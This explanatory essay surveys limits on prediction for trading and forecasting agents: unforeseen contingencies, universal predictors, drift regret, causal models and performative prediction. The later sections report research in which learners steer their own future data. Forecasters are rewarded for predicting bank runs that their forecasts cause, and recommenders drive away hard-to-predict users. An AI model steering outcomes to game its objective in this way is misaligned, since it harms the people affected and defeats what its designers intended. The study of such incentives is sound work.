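In Lucas's examples, the economist at least knows which policy might change. *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) surveys attempts to model events that the agent hasn't thought of at all. This is different from giving an event zero probability, because an uninformative remark such as "this might or might not happen" can change the agent's decision if the agent hadn't thought of the event.

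In their example, an agent can buy an umbrella, save its money or invest in Haiti. The umbrella is worth 5 if it rains and 6 if it doesn't, and saving is worth 0 if it rains and 8 if it doesn't. The investment is worth 10, or −100 if there is a revolution. Suppose the agent has thought only about the weather and implicitly assumes there will be no revolution. It expects 10 from the investment whatever the weather, so it invests. Then somebody remarks that there might or might not be a revolution. The remark gives no evidence either way, but if the agent now puts the chance of a revolution above about 4.5%, the umbrella has a higher expected value than the investment whether or not it rains.

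Standard models of knowledge can't represent this agent. They start from a list of states, each of which describes everything relevant, and assume that the agent knows the whole list. Whenever such an agent doesn't know something, it knows that it doesn't. This fits a basketball fan who never saw the score of a game between Vancouver and Sacramento, but not one who has never imagined a professional team in Toulouse and so doesn't know there is anything to find out. Dekel and colleagues proved that no standard model can capture this kind of unawareness, roughly because such a model uses the same list for the analyst's description of the world and the agent's.

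The POMDPs in the previous section use a list of this kind, which is why an entropy reward can't account for an event missing from the list. Later models, some of which Brunnermeier cites, give agents state spaces of different richness. These can represent an agent that is unaware of something, but the modeler has to know what the agent is missing.

Awareness may not be enough either. *Unforeseen contingencies* (Al-Najjar, Anderlini and Felli, 2002) models events whose probabilities and consequences people know but which they can't fully describe. Every description leaves out some feature that matters, so no contract can cover the event exactly. A designer who tried to specify such an event in an objective would have the same difficulty.

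Some gaps in knowledge are harmless. Dekel and colleagues point out that a commuter with a good estimate of how long each route takes doesn't need to have considered construction sites or ambulances. This fits Brunnermeier's definition, because more detail wouldn't change the commuter's choice. But an agent that has to understand the market completely has no particular choice to make, so it can't call any gap harmless for this reason.

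### Will cheap analysis make markets easier to understand?

AI could still greatly improve our understanding of markets. In the 1980 model, cheaper research makes prices more informative, and AI makes research cheaper. Brunnermeier expects AI to help central banks extract signals from scattered data and to help supervisors monitor markets on a scale no human examiner could match. It might also help explain the sudden crashes that automated trading has caused. He thinks the advantages of AI in finance probably outweigh the risks.

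He is concerned about what he calls asymmetric understanding, in which one side understands how the other will respond, but the other side's best model of the first is systematically wrong. His example is a 2016 game of Go between Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Professional commentators at first thought AlphaGo's 37th move was a mistake, but it later helped AlphaGo win the game. AI agents can learn how people behave from a vast amount of human writing, but people may be unable to express an agent's decision rule in concepts they have.

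This affects prices because, in the 1980 model, traders who don't pay for research can learn from the price only if they know how prices and returns are related, which they learn by watching that relationship hold over many periods. If the price depends on AI agents whose strategies keep changing and which nobody can interpret, other traders can't infer the information behind it. They would then learn less from prices than they do today, even if research were almost free. Brunnermeier adds that AI also makes false information cheap to produce, so checking information becomes the bottleneck.

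Raghuram Rajan, in his *Discussion of Brunnermeier's "Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance"*, questions whether any of this is new. He asks whether humans are easier to explain than AI, and whether the contest will be between humans and AI or between humans with AI on both sides. Capital and collateral requirements already help finance deal with people whose behavior is hard to explain. He also suggests that AI might keep trading when humans panic. He thinks the greater danger may be that AI traders all act alike. To test this, he asked three chatbots to rewrite the opening of "Mary Had a Little Lamb" more elegantly. They produced three quite different verses, which he takes as a sign that variety among models makes coordinated behavior less likely. But Brunnermeier counts that variety among the reasons prices will become harder to interpret.

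Neither economist measures how readable prices have become. Rajan's nursery rhyme anecdote is about writing style, not trading. Brunnermeier calls his discussion of policy speculative and treats asymmetric understanding as an extreme scenario. He leaves new tests of market efficiency and a measure of the gap between human and AI understanding for future work. The reporter Ann Saphir described his paper as "mostly devoid of the equations" usual at Jackson Hole.

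The Go example partly supports both of them. The experts misread the move at first but later worked out its logic, and AlphaGo's success led human players to play better and more inventively. They had time to catch up because the rules of Go don't change. In a market, people would have to decipher AI strategies faster than the strategies change. If several of those AI traders had the goal of understanding the market completely, each would also have to understand the others, and start again whenever one of them learned something.

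## Can any agent predict accurately in every regime?

No agent can guarantee accurate predictions in every regime, even though the objective is easy to write. A designer can score each forecast with log loss, which is higher when the forecast gave less probability to what happened, and average the scores over time. An agent that gives an 80% chance to a rise in price loses 0.32 bits if the price rises and 2.32 bits if it falls. An agent that knows nothing about the price will lose exactly 1 bit a day if it forecasts 50% every day.

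A fair standard for accuracy is that the agent's forecasts approach those of someone who knew the market's true rules. Zero loss is impossible in some markets because they are partly random. In the two-regime market, even the best possible forecaster loses 0.286 bits a day on average. The fairer standard is still hard to meet in every regime, because the agent's forecasts must approach the informed forecaster's whatever the true rules are.

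### A market that does the opposite

Suppose the agent's predictor is a computer program that forecasts "up" or "down" for tomorrow from the record of past price moves. If each day's price move is set by running the same program the evening before and taking the opposite of its forecast, the predictor will be wrong every day.

For example, a simple predictor might forecast that tomorrow's move will be the same as today's. It will always be wrong in a market that alternates between up and down, even though that pattern is easy to predict. If the designer adds a rule for alternating prices, the improved program will be wrong every time in a market that moves opposite to its forecasts.

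*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2018) proves that every computable predictor fails on some sequence, even with unlimited data and computing time. A market that always does the opposite of what an agent predicts can be generated by a program only slightly longer than the agent's predictor, since it needs only a short added instruction to reverse the output. Forecasting probabilities doesn't help, because the market can pick whichever move the agent considers less likely. The agent gave that move a probability of at most 50%, so it loses at least 1 bit every day, which is no better than always forecasting 50%. Randomizing doesn't help much either, since the market can simulate the predictor repeatedly to estimate its odds.

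The philosopher Hilary Putnam used an argument of this kind in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap, who was trying to develop a formal logic of induction. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) describes it as a conflict between two requirements for a universal prediction method. The method should eventually detect every pattern that a computer could generate, and a computer should be able to run it. Legg also credits the statistician Philip Dawid, who noted that every statistical forecasting system is miscalibrated on some sequences. For example, events it calls 70% likely might not happen 70% of the time.

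A bigger predictor can learn more markets, but no predictor can learn them all. Legg proved that a predictor must be roughly n bits long to learn every sequence generated by programs of up to n bits. Predictors of about that length exist. So an agent with a million-bit predictor might be able to learn every market that a million-bit program could generate, but it could not learn some slightly more complicated market.

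A predictor can still succeed in practice, though the argument shows that none is guaranteed to. Each predictor has an opposite market, but the real market need not be that one. The weather, for example, doesn't depend on what forecasters expect. Markets are less safe because traders react to each other's forecasts, as the next section discusses. The practical lesson for any other source of data comes from *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (Ryabko, 2019), which concludes from the same argument that a forecaster who assumes nothing about the source, or about the rivals to beat, can do no better than give every outcome the same probability.

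### What an incomputable predictor can do

A forecaster who doesn't know which rules are right can combine many of them. A mixture predictor gives each rule a starting weight, forecasts the weighted average, and raises the weights of rules that have forecast well. This is ordinary Bayesian updating. If the mixture has 1,024 equally weighted rules, it gives any record of prices at least 1/1,024 of the probability that the best rule gives it. Since log₂ 1,024 = 10, the mixture falls at most 10 bits behind the best rule in total, or an average of 0.04 bits a day over a 250-day trading year. This bound holds even if none of the rules generated the prices.

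In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed applying this idea to all the rules that a computer could follow. The resulting predictor eventually forecasts correctly on every sequence that a program can generate, including the opposite market of every computable predictor. Putnam's argument doesn't apply to this predictor because no computer can run it, so no program can generate its opposite market.

An agent can't use this predictor directly. As with the most general knowledge-seeking agents, a computer can only approximate its forecasts, and nobody can tell when an approximation is good enough. A trader who needs a forecast by tomorrow morning has to stop the computation at some point. Sterkenburg points out that if the trader follows a computable rule for when to stop, the approximation is itself a computable predictor, so it will never learn some patterns that the exact predictor would.

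The starting weights are also partly arbitrary. Solomonoff gave more weight to sequences with shorter programs, but the length of a program depends on the programming language. For any given record of prices, two languages can lead to forecasts that differ by any amount. Defenders reply that these differences fade as data accumulate, and that the method can be approximated even though it can't be computed. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that these replies are incompatible, because no computable approximation behaves like the original in the long run. Two people who use different approximations may therefore never agree.

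The guarantee that Solomonoff's predictor is reliable also assumes that a computable process generates the data, but natural processes may not be computable. Sterkenburg concludes that the advice to approximate this ideal amounts to little more than advice to consider as many hypotheses as possible. Any usable method has built-in assumptions that suit some circumstances and not others, so a designer does better to ask which ones the agent makes.

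Ryabko's book gives a reason to consider a large set of hypotheses. If the set includes the true source, some mixture over it predicts almost as well as any predictor could, however large the set is. If the true source is missing and the set has too many hypotheses to list one by one, every mixture over it may fall permanently behind the best hypothesis, even when some other predictor could keep up.

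### Stationary markets

A weaker demand would require accuracy only when the rules of the world stay the same. A process is stationary if the probability of any pattern is the same whenever someone starts watching. The two-regime market switches between calm and turbulent, but it is stationary if its first day is equally likely to be either, because the nightly 5% chance of a switch never changes.

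In 1988, Boris Ryabko constructed a predictor that works for every stationary process with a finite number of possible outcomes, so an agent using it doesn't need to know which of these processes it faces. The predictor can be a mixture of predictors, where one ignores the past, one looks back a day, one looks back two days, and so on.

But this result is about average error. The same work showed that no predictor can make its error on each day shrink to zero for every stationary process. A predictor could make terrible forecasts on days 10, 100, 1,000 and so on forever, and its average error would still approach zero because the bad days become rarer. Those days could matter most for a trading agent, but they would barely affect an objective that averages log loss.

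Ryabko and Ryabko (2015), in *Predicting the outcomes of every process...*, showed that no predictor works wherever some stationary model would predict well. A designer might want such a predictor because a real market is unlikely to be exactly stationary. Their proof is short. For any fixed sequence of ups and downs, however irregular, they construct a stationary model that predicts it well.

1. The model has a counter, which reads 1, 2, 3 and so on. When the counter reads j, the model outputs the jth move of the sequence.
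2. After each move, the counter goes up by one with probability j²/(j + 1)². Otherwise it returns to 1.
3. These probabilities approach 1 quickly enough that the model sometimes plays very long stretches of the sequence, but slowly enough that the counter keeps returning to 1. This makes the model stationary.

The probability that the model plays the first n moves without a return is proportional to 1/n², so its total loss on the sequence is at most about 2 log₂ n bits plus a small constant. That is about 21 bits over the first 1,000 days, or 0.02 bits a day, and the daily average keeps falling.

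Every fixed sequence has some stationary model that predicts it, so a predictor that worked wherever a stationary model works would have to predict every fixed sequence. No predictor can, because for each one there is a sequence whose every term differs from what it predicts. Incomputable predictors fail too, since the sequences here don't have to be computable.

A universal predictor exists for all processes that some model with finitely many hidden states can predict. This includes the two-regime market, which has two hidden states, and would include a market with a thousand regimes. No universal predictor exists for all processes that can be predicted by models with infinitely many hidden states, like the counter. An agent may therefore be able to predict well, on average and eventually, wherever a finite list of regimes is enough, but this can't be guaranteed for "every regime" without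 such a limit.

### The cost of drift

These results describe the long run and don't measure how much an agent loses while it is learning. In a market whose rules drift, the agent is always learning. Dynamic regret measures these losses by comparing the agent's total loss with that of always choosing what was best at each moment.

Suppose an agent has K trading strategies and uses one each day. Each strategy pays a random amount between 0 and 1, and its average payoff can change from day to day. The agent sees only the payoff of the strategy it used. Researchers call this a bandit problem, after slot machines. Let V be the total drift over T days, which adds up the largest change in any strategy's average payoff from each day to the next. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, proved that, in the worst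 case, every agent's dynamic regret is at least

C (KV)^(1/3) T^(2/3),

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on K, V or T. Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, give a short derivation.

1. Split the T days into blocks of B days. In each block, one strategy pays Δ more than the others on average. The better strategy changes unpredictably from block to block, so nothing the agent learned earlier helps.
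2. To detect a gap of Δ through the noise, the agent has to try each strategy about 1/Δ² times, or K/Δ² times in all. If Δ = √(K/B), this takes the whole block. The agent therefore spends much of the block on the wrong strategies and loses an amount proportional to BΔ = √(KB).
3. Each change of the best strategy uses up Δ of the total drift, and there are about T/B changes. The total drift is then ΔT/B, which equals V when B = K^(1/3) (T/V)^(2/3).
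4. The total loss is the number of blocks times the loss per block, (T/B) × √(KB). With this value of B, it equals (KV)^(1/3) T^(2/3).

For two strategies and a drift of 0.001 a day, each block lasts about 126 days, or half a trading year. The gap between the strategies is 0.126, and the average loss per day is 0.126 times a constant. In this example, the constant can't be more than one half, because an agent that picked strategies at random would lose only 0.063 a day. If the drift were ten times slower, the blocks would last about 585 days and the loss would only about halve, to 0.058 times the constant. Reducing the loss tenfold would require a drift a thousand times slower.

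More experience doesn't remove this loss if the drift is steady. V and the total regret then both grow in proportion to T, so the average loss per day stays the same. The table compares this with a market that doesn't drift, where the best achievable loss per day is proportional to √(K/T). All the figures are for two strategies and leave out constants.

| Days | No drift | Drift of 0.0001 a day | Drift of 0.001 a day |
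|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.058 | 0.126 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0014 | 0.058 | 0.126 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.00014 | 0.058 | 0.126 |

Ten thousand trading days is already 40 years. An agent that trades more often can learn faster, but its loss per trade shrinks only with the cube root of the drift per trade. If it traded a thousand times a day and the market drifted at the same speed, the drift per trade would be a thousand times smaller, but the loss per trade would be only ten times smaller.

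Simple methods match the bound, so it isn't too pessimistic about the worst case. Besbes and colleagues took a standard learning algorithm and made it forget everything at regular intervals. Its worst-case regret matches the bound except for a factor that depends weakly on the number of strategies, and Wei and Srivastava removed that factor with a different algorithm. The agent has to forget because old data mislead it, but if it forgets too often, it has too little data to average out the noise. In simulations with two strategies and a fixed total drift, Besbes and colleagues found that regret grew roughly as T^0.70, close to the predicted T^(2/3). As they let the total drift grow nearly in proportion to T, the exponent rose to about 1.

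An agent that knows how its market changes can do better than the worst case, but some of the loss may be permanent. Suppose one strategy is best in calm markets and another in turbulent ones, and the agent learns each day's regime only after the market closes. It will use the wrong strategy on some days, say 5%, however long it trades.

### Refinements from 2026

Unlike a pure forecaster, the bandit agent can't see how the other strategies would have done. But drift causes errors even for a forecaster who sees everything. *Operational Regimes in Non-Convex Optimization* (2026) analyzes an agent that tracks a moving quantity by averaging its last W noisy observations. If the quantity drifts by ν a day, the average is out of date by up to νW/2. If the noise has standard deviation σ, averaging reduces it to about σ/√W. With ν = 0.001 and σ = 1, a window of 100 days gives an error of about 0.05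 + 0.10 = 0.15. A window of 25 days gives about 0.21 because it is noisier, and a window of 400 days gives 0.25 because it is more out of date. The best achievable error is again proportional to the cube root of the drift.

The same cube root appears in classification, where an agent learns to sort examples into two groups. *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2026) gives an algorithm for the case where the boundary between the groups moves and some labels are wrong. The algorithm's extra error is proportional to the cube root of the drift rate.

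Less noise helps, but an agent in a drifting world still has to keep checking its alternatives. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (Zhang, 2026) considers strategies whose payoffs have no randomness at all. A strategy that was inferior last month can become the best while the payoff of the agent's current strategy stays the same. The agent can discover this only by trying the other strategy again, which usually lowers its payoff. With K strategies and total drift V over T days, the unavoidable regret is proportional to √(KVT) when V is at least 1. For two strategies and a drift of 0.001 a day, that is about 0.045 a day, compared with 0.126 when payoffs are noisy, up to constant factors.

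Most of these guarantees assume that somebody tells the agent how much the world will drift. In 2019, Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, in *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity*, gave a method for agents that don't know the total drift, at the price of a regret that grows as V^(1/4) T^(3/4). Their agent runs one learning algorithm on top of another to choose how far back to look. Several papers from 2026 reduce what the agent needs to know:

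- Rumi and Cesa-Bianchi (2026), in *Parameter-Free Dynamic Regret for Unconstrained Linear Bandits*, solved a long-standing open problem with an algorithm that achieves the best possible regret, up to logarithmic factors, without knowing how many times the best action will switch.
- *Parameter-Free Dynamic Regret under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) allows noise with occasional extreme values, which are common in financial data. An agent that knows the total movement but not the noise level pays only a fixed numerical factor for its ignorance.
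- *Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions* (2026) lets the available actions depend on what happened earlier. Its algorithm matches the best possible growth rate, up to logarithmic factors, if the agent knows the total drift, but not knowing it costs extra.

Zhang found that this ignorance can greatly increase an agent's losses when payoffs have no noise. An agent that knows the market won't change can settle on the best strategy after trying each one once, but an agent that doesn't know this has to keep testing the others. Zhang proved that no single agent can come close to the best informed agent in every case, and that the worst-case ratio between their losses grows at least as fast as (T/K)^(1/4), where T is the number of rounds and K is the number of strategies. For two strategies and 20,000 rounds, this bound is 10, up to a constant factor.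 None of these refinements removes the permanent loss. In Rumi and Cesa-Bianchi's setting, for instance, the best possible regret still grows in proportion to time if the best action keeps switching at a steady rate.

### What an agent must know to adapt

A bandit agent adapts to a change by trial and error, but someone who wants accuracy in every regime usually wants the agent to do well from the first day of a new regime, before it has any data. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that any agent that does well under a large enough set of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. A causal model describes which variables influence which others, and so what would happen if somebody changed one of them.

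The proof recovers the model from the agent's decisions. Suppose an agent decides each day whether to hedge against turbulence. Hedging earns 1 if the market is turbulent and loses 1 if it is calm, so the agent should hedge when the chance of turbulence is above 50%. An examiner tells the agent that somebody will force the market into turbulence with probability q and otherwise leave it alone. The examiner raises q until the agent starts to hedge. If that happens at q = 37.5%, the examiner can solve 0.375 + 0.625p = 0.5 to find that the agent estimates the natural chance of turbulence at p = 20%.

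The examiner then says that the exchange has doubled its margin requirement, and repeats the test. If the agent now starts to hedge at about q = 44.4%, p has fallen to 10%. The agent's decisions show how much it thinks the margin requirement affects turbulence. If those decisions were the best possible, both values of p must be right.

Richens and Everitt show that, with enough tests like these, an examiner could recover the whole network of causes that lead to the outcome, including variables the agent never observes. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best ones, the recovered model is slightly wrong and may miss weak causal links. When the agent's regret is small, the model's error grows in proportion to it. They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to make good decisions under these changes.

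An agent that decides as well as possible in every regime must have a model that contains every cause of the outcome. An objective that demands the best possible performance in every regime therefore assumes closure, even though it doesn't mention the agent's model.

The theorem assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the environment that determines its payoff, which is reasonable for a small trader's hedge but not for a large fund's sale. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to agents that do affect their environment, and a 2025 follow-up by Richens and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for agents that can achieve a sufficiently diverse set of simple goals. The theorem also assumes that the best decision depends on the state of the environment, since an agent that should always hedge can do so without understanding anything. Finally, it holds for almost all environments,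 but not for some finely balanced ones in which a variable influences the outcome without ever changing which decision is best.

Each change either sets a variable to a value or transforms it in a way that doesn't depend on the other variables, and the agent knows which change has happened. Richens and Everitt point out that giving the agent this knowledge makes the result stronger, because an agent that could adapt without being told would need to know at least as much. But for the result to hold, the agent has to cope with such changes to every variable in the environment. An agent that copes with fewer changes may have only part of the causal model.

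The theorem also doesn't show that an agent can acquire the model it needs. Data from a market that nobody has interfered with generally can't reveal which variables are causes and which are effects. An agent that had only seen prices from before the exchange changed its margin requirement couldn't choose between the previous section's two models of turbulence, no matter how much computing power it had.

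Outside observers face a similar limit when predicting an agent's behavior. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, by Bellot, Richens and Everitt, studies what an observer can infer about a competent agent's decisions in new conditions from its behavior in familiar ones. The observer can sometimes rule out an action because the agent would consider it inferior, but in general can only identify a range of possible decisions.

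Finally, Richens and Everitt exclude cases where new variables enter the environment, so the theorem doesn't cover unforeseen events such as a cyberattack that closes the exchange.

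## What if the prediction changes the thing predicted?

A public forecast can come true even if people react to it. Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) showed this for economic forecasts, and Herbert Simon showed it for election forecasts the same year. They were responding to the view that social scientists can't make correct public predictions, because people who hear a prediction may change what they do.

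For example, suppose an analyst publishes a probability q that depositors will rush to withdraw their money from a certain bank this month. Some depositors read the forecast and worry, so the chance of a bank run becomes

p(q) = 0.3 + 0.2q.

A forecast of 30% would be too low, because publishing it makes the chance 36%. A forecast of 36% would also be slightly low, because publishing it makes the chance 37.2%. A forecast of 37.5% would be accurate, because publishing it makes the chance exactly 37.5%.

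Both 1954 papers use a theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer about fixed points, which are values that a function returns unchanged, like 0.375 here. For a single probability, a graph shows why a fixed point exists. If we plot the chance of a run against the forecast, the two are equal along the diagonal. The curve can't start below the diagonal, since no chance is below 0%, and it can't end above it, since no chance is above 100%. If the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere. Brouwer's theorem extends this to forecasts of many quantities at once.

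The argument also covers forecasts that tend to defeat themselves. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, argued that at least one correct prediction exists in most such cases. But Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, there may be no statistically correct public prediction unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. This is true even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

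Even when a correct forecast exists, finding it requires a model of how depositors would respond to every forecast the analyst might publish, including those the analyst never publishes.

### Stable forecasts and best-scoring forecasts

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, brought the problem into machine learning. Performative prediction is prediction that changes the probability of the thing predicted. Their examples include a bank that charges a borrower more interest because it predicts a default, which makes the default more likely. They distinguish two goals for a forecaster:

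- A forecast is performatively stable if no other forecast would score better in the world that this forecast creates.
- A forecast is performatively optimal if it has the best score when each forecast is scored in the world that it creates itself.

Suppose the analyst's employer scores forecasts by squared error, so the loss is (1 − q)² if there is a run and q² if there isn't. The expected loss is

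p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term on the right measures how far the forecast is from the true chance. The second measures how random the outcome is, and it is largest when the chance is 50%. If the analyst can't affect p, the best forecast is p itself, so squared error normally rewards honesty.

At the bank, the analyst's forecast q does affect p. The stable forecast is 37.5%, with an expected loss of 0.2344. Substituting p = 0.3 + 0.2q gives a loss of 0.6q² − 0.4q + 0.3, which has its minimum of 0.2333 at q = 1/3. The true chance of a run is then 36.7%, so the best-scoring forecast is wrong by about 3 percentage points. It scores better than the stable forecast because it makes a run slightly less likely, and a chance further from 50% is easier to predict.

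That difference is tiny and the lower forecast is harmless. But if depositors react more strongly, so that p = 0.3 + 0.6q, the stable forecast is 75% and the loss simplifies to 0.3 − 0.2q², which keeps falling as q rises to 1.

| Forecast | Chance of a run it causes | Loss from error | Loss from randomness | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 0.0900 | 0.2100 | 0.3000 |
| 30% | 48% | 0.0324 | 0.2496 | 0.2820 |
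| 75% | 75% | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.0100 | 0.0900 | 0.1000 |

The analyst gets the best score by forecasting a 100% chance of a run, even though that forecast makes the run 90% likely, so it is off by 10 points. A 75% forecast would be exactly right, because it would make the run 75% likely. An objective that rewards accuracy can therefore reward steering the outcome toward something easy to predict. This can happen even if the analyst doesn't want a run and can only influence the bank through people who hear the forecast.

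Changing the scoring rule doesn't solve the problem. Log loss, which the previous section used, rules out a forecast of 100% because the penalty is infinite if no run happens. But the forecast with the lowest expected loss is about 95%, which makes a run 87% likely. Its expected loss is 0.63 bits, compared with 0.81 bits for the stable forecast.

Zezulka and Genin argue in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* that the meaning of accuracy becomes ambiguous when predictions influence outcomes. At this bank, someone could reasonably call either the 75% forecast or the 100% forecast more accurate, depending on whether they care about being right or about the score. An instruction to "predict bank runs accurately" doesn't specify which kind of accuracy to aim for.

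Stability is also easier for an examiner to check than optimality. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) points out that stability is a property of a single model, while proving a model optimal means comparing it with every other model, each judged in the world it creates. To check the 75% forecast, an examiner could publish it for many similar banks and count the runs. To confirm by experiment that 100% scores best, the examiner would also have to publish other forecasts, some of which would cause runs.

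### Where retraining leads

An analyst who doesn't know how depositors react can still reach the stable forecast by retraining. The analyst publishes a forecast for many similar banks, observes how often runs happen, and publishes that frequency as the next forecast. At the banks with the weaker reaction, the forecasts run 30%, 36%, 37.2% and 37.4%, approaching 37.5%.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining always settles on a single stable model if

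ε < γ/β.

ε measures how strongly outcomes react to a change in the model. The other two numbers describe the loss function. γ is the slowest rate at which its slope changes as the model changes, and β is the fastest rate at which its slope can change as either the model or the outcome changes. For a squared-error forecast of one event, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is that ε is below 1, meaning that a change in the forecast must move the chance of a run by less than the change itself. Both reactions above meet this condition. With the stronger one, each round of retraining closes 40% of the remaining gap between the forecast and 75%, so an analyst who starts at 30% gets within 0.3 percentage points of 75% after ten rounds.

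Retraining does not lead to the forecast that a run is certain, because it picks the forecast that best fits the latest record without comparing the outcomes that different forecasts would cause. Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models are close together when reactions are weak, but their bound on the distance is loose. For the bank with the stronger reaction, it allows a gap of 60 percentage points, while the actual gap is 25.

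If reactions change abruptly as the forecast changes, there may be no stable forecast. Suppose the government promises to rescue the bank whenever the forecast chance of a run is 50% or higher, and this promise prevents the run. Below 50%, a run is certain. An analyst who retrains on only the latest outcome will alternate between forecasts of 0% and 100% forever and be wrong every time. Perdomo and colleagues give this example in abstract form.

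Jumps are common in practice. Farina and Perdomo describe public schools in Wisconsin that give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. Students just below the cutoff then graduate more often than those just above it.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, showed that learning can lead to stability however the data change in response to the model, even if they jump arbitrarily. Their result covers any no-regret algorithm, meaning one whose average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. This is an easier standard than dynamic regret, which compares the agent with the best choice at each moment. The result guarantees stability only for a random mixture of all the models the algorithm has used. This means that no single model would have scored better than the mixture, on average,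 on the data the mixture produced.

The proof works because a no-regret algorithm does well even against an opponent who sees each model before choosing the data to test it on. People who react to a forecast can't do more harm than such an opponent, so the algorithm's average loss still approaches that of the best fixed model. This is what it means for the mixture to be stable. On average, the remaining gap is at most the total regret divided by the number of rounds. For an analyst who always forecasts the average of all past outcomes, the bound after 1,000 forecasts is about 0.008 in squared error.

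In the rescue example, this analyst's forecasts might be 0%, 100%, 50%, 33%, 50%, 40%, 50% and 43%, approaching 50%. Runs happen about half the time, as a 50% forecast would suggest, but the outcomes aren't random. Someone who knew the government's rule could predict every run with certainty from the forecast. The mixture is stable because no single fixed forecast would have done better.

Randomizing also avoids a computational problem. Farina and Perdomo cite a proof by Anagnostides and colleagues that if reactions are strong, a single stable model may exist but be intractable to find. They also extend their own result to several forecasters who influence the same data, and to reactions that depend on the whole history of forecasts. But a stable mixture need not be optimal, and a stable forecast need not be good for anyone. For the bank with the stronger reaction, the stable forecast is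 75%, which means runs at three out of four such banks.

### How training can reveal an incentive to steer

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether learning algorithms exploit their influence over their own data. A news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks could raise its score by learning its readers' tastes, or by driving away readers whose tastes are hard to predict. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if a learner behaves as though the incentive weren't there. They designed two simple tests in which a learner could do better by changing its future data, although its designers didn't want it to.

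In one test, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that are zero on average, and its loss is squared error. Predicting zero for both gives the lowest loss on any single step. Predicting just above 0.5 for one number adds about 0.25 to the current loss, but any prediction above 0.5 makes the other number exactly zero, rather than random, on the next step.

The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting raises the current reward by half a point but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. The designers train the learner to maximize only its current reward, so it should always defect.

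Ordinary training passed both tests and almost never revealed the incentive. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a method for tuning settings such as the learning rate. It trains many learners in parallel, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly adjusts the copies' settings. With large populations, the learners often sacrificed present performance to get easier data or higher rewards later. The loss function and the reward were unchanged, but the selection step compared learners after their earlier choices had affected their results.

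The same thing could happen to bank forecasters. Suppose a firm assigns ten forecasters to separate banks, all with the stronger reaction, and starts them with forecasts ranging from a 10% to a 100% chance of a run. After many months, it copies the forecaster with the lowest average loss. That would be the one forecasting a 100% chance, because higher forecasts score better at these banks. Retraining a single forecaster on the record would instead have led to a forecast of 75%.

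Selection over longer periods did not fully explain the failures, because learners still failed when selection came after every move. Krueger and colleagues suspected that cooperation appears to go with high rewards because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round. To check, they ran Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action, without selection among learners. In three of five runs it cooperated about 80–90% of the time, although they had set it to ignore future rewards.

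The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. If a learner sacrifices its own score to make the next step easier, the benefit goes to whichever learner arrives next, so the first learner gains no advantage over its rivals. Context swapping reduced the unwanted behavior to near the level of ordinary training in both tests, though learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time in some settings with small populations and frequent selection.

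It did not work in a more realistic simulation of a news site, where showing users an article increases their interest in its topic and users who dislike the top article visit less often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and changed the audience faster. The audience typically ended up with only one type of user. At the same accuracy, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training only among recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time, so the more accurate ones exploited the incentive more.

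Krueger and colleagues designed all of these small simulations so that steering was possible. The results show that a routine change to training can be enough to reveal the incentive, but not how often this happens in deployed systems. An agent whose objective rewards removing uncertainty has a more direct incentive to make the world predictable, as the next section discusses.

### The Scientist AI

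LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is trying to build a predictor whose training never contains such an incentive. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed the system, which they called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It would explain observations and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals in the world, and people could use it to check the actions of AI agents they don't fully trust. To keep it from influencing the events it predicts, they proposed training it with an objective that doesn't depend on interaction with the real world and asking it only about counterfactuals (what would happen if something were the case).

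Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) set out the formal version in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Its central component, the Predictor, takes a statement such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1, 2030" and returns a probability. In the training data, measurements, program outputs and proofs count as facts, while almost everything else is recorded as something someone said. A rumor that a bank is insolvent would be recorded as the fact that somebody spread it, and the Predictor would have to estimate whether the bank was insolvent. The Predictor is trained to match the Bayesian posterior, the set of probabilities that follows from a starting belief and a fixed dataset.

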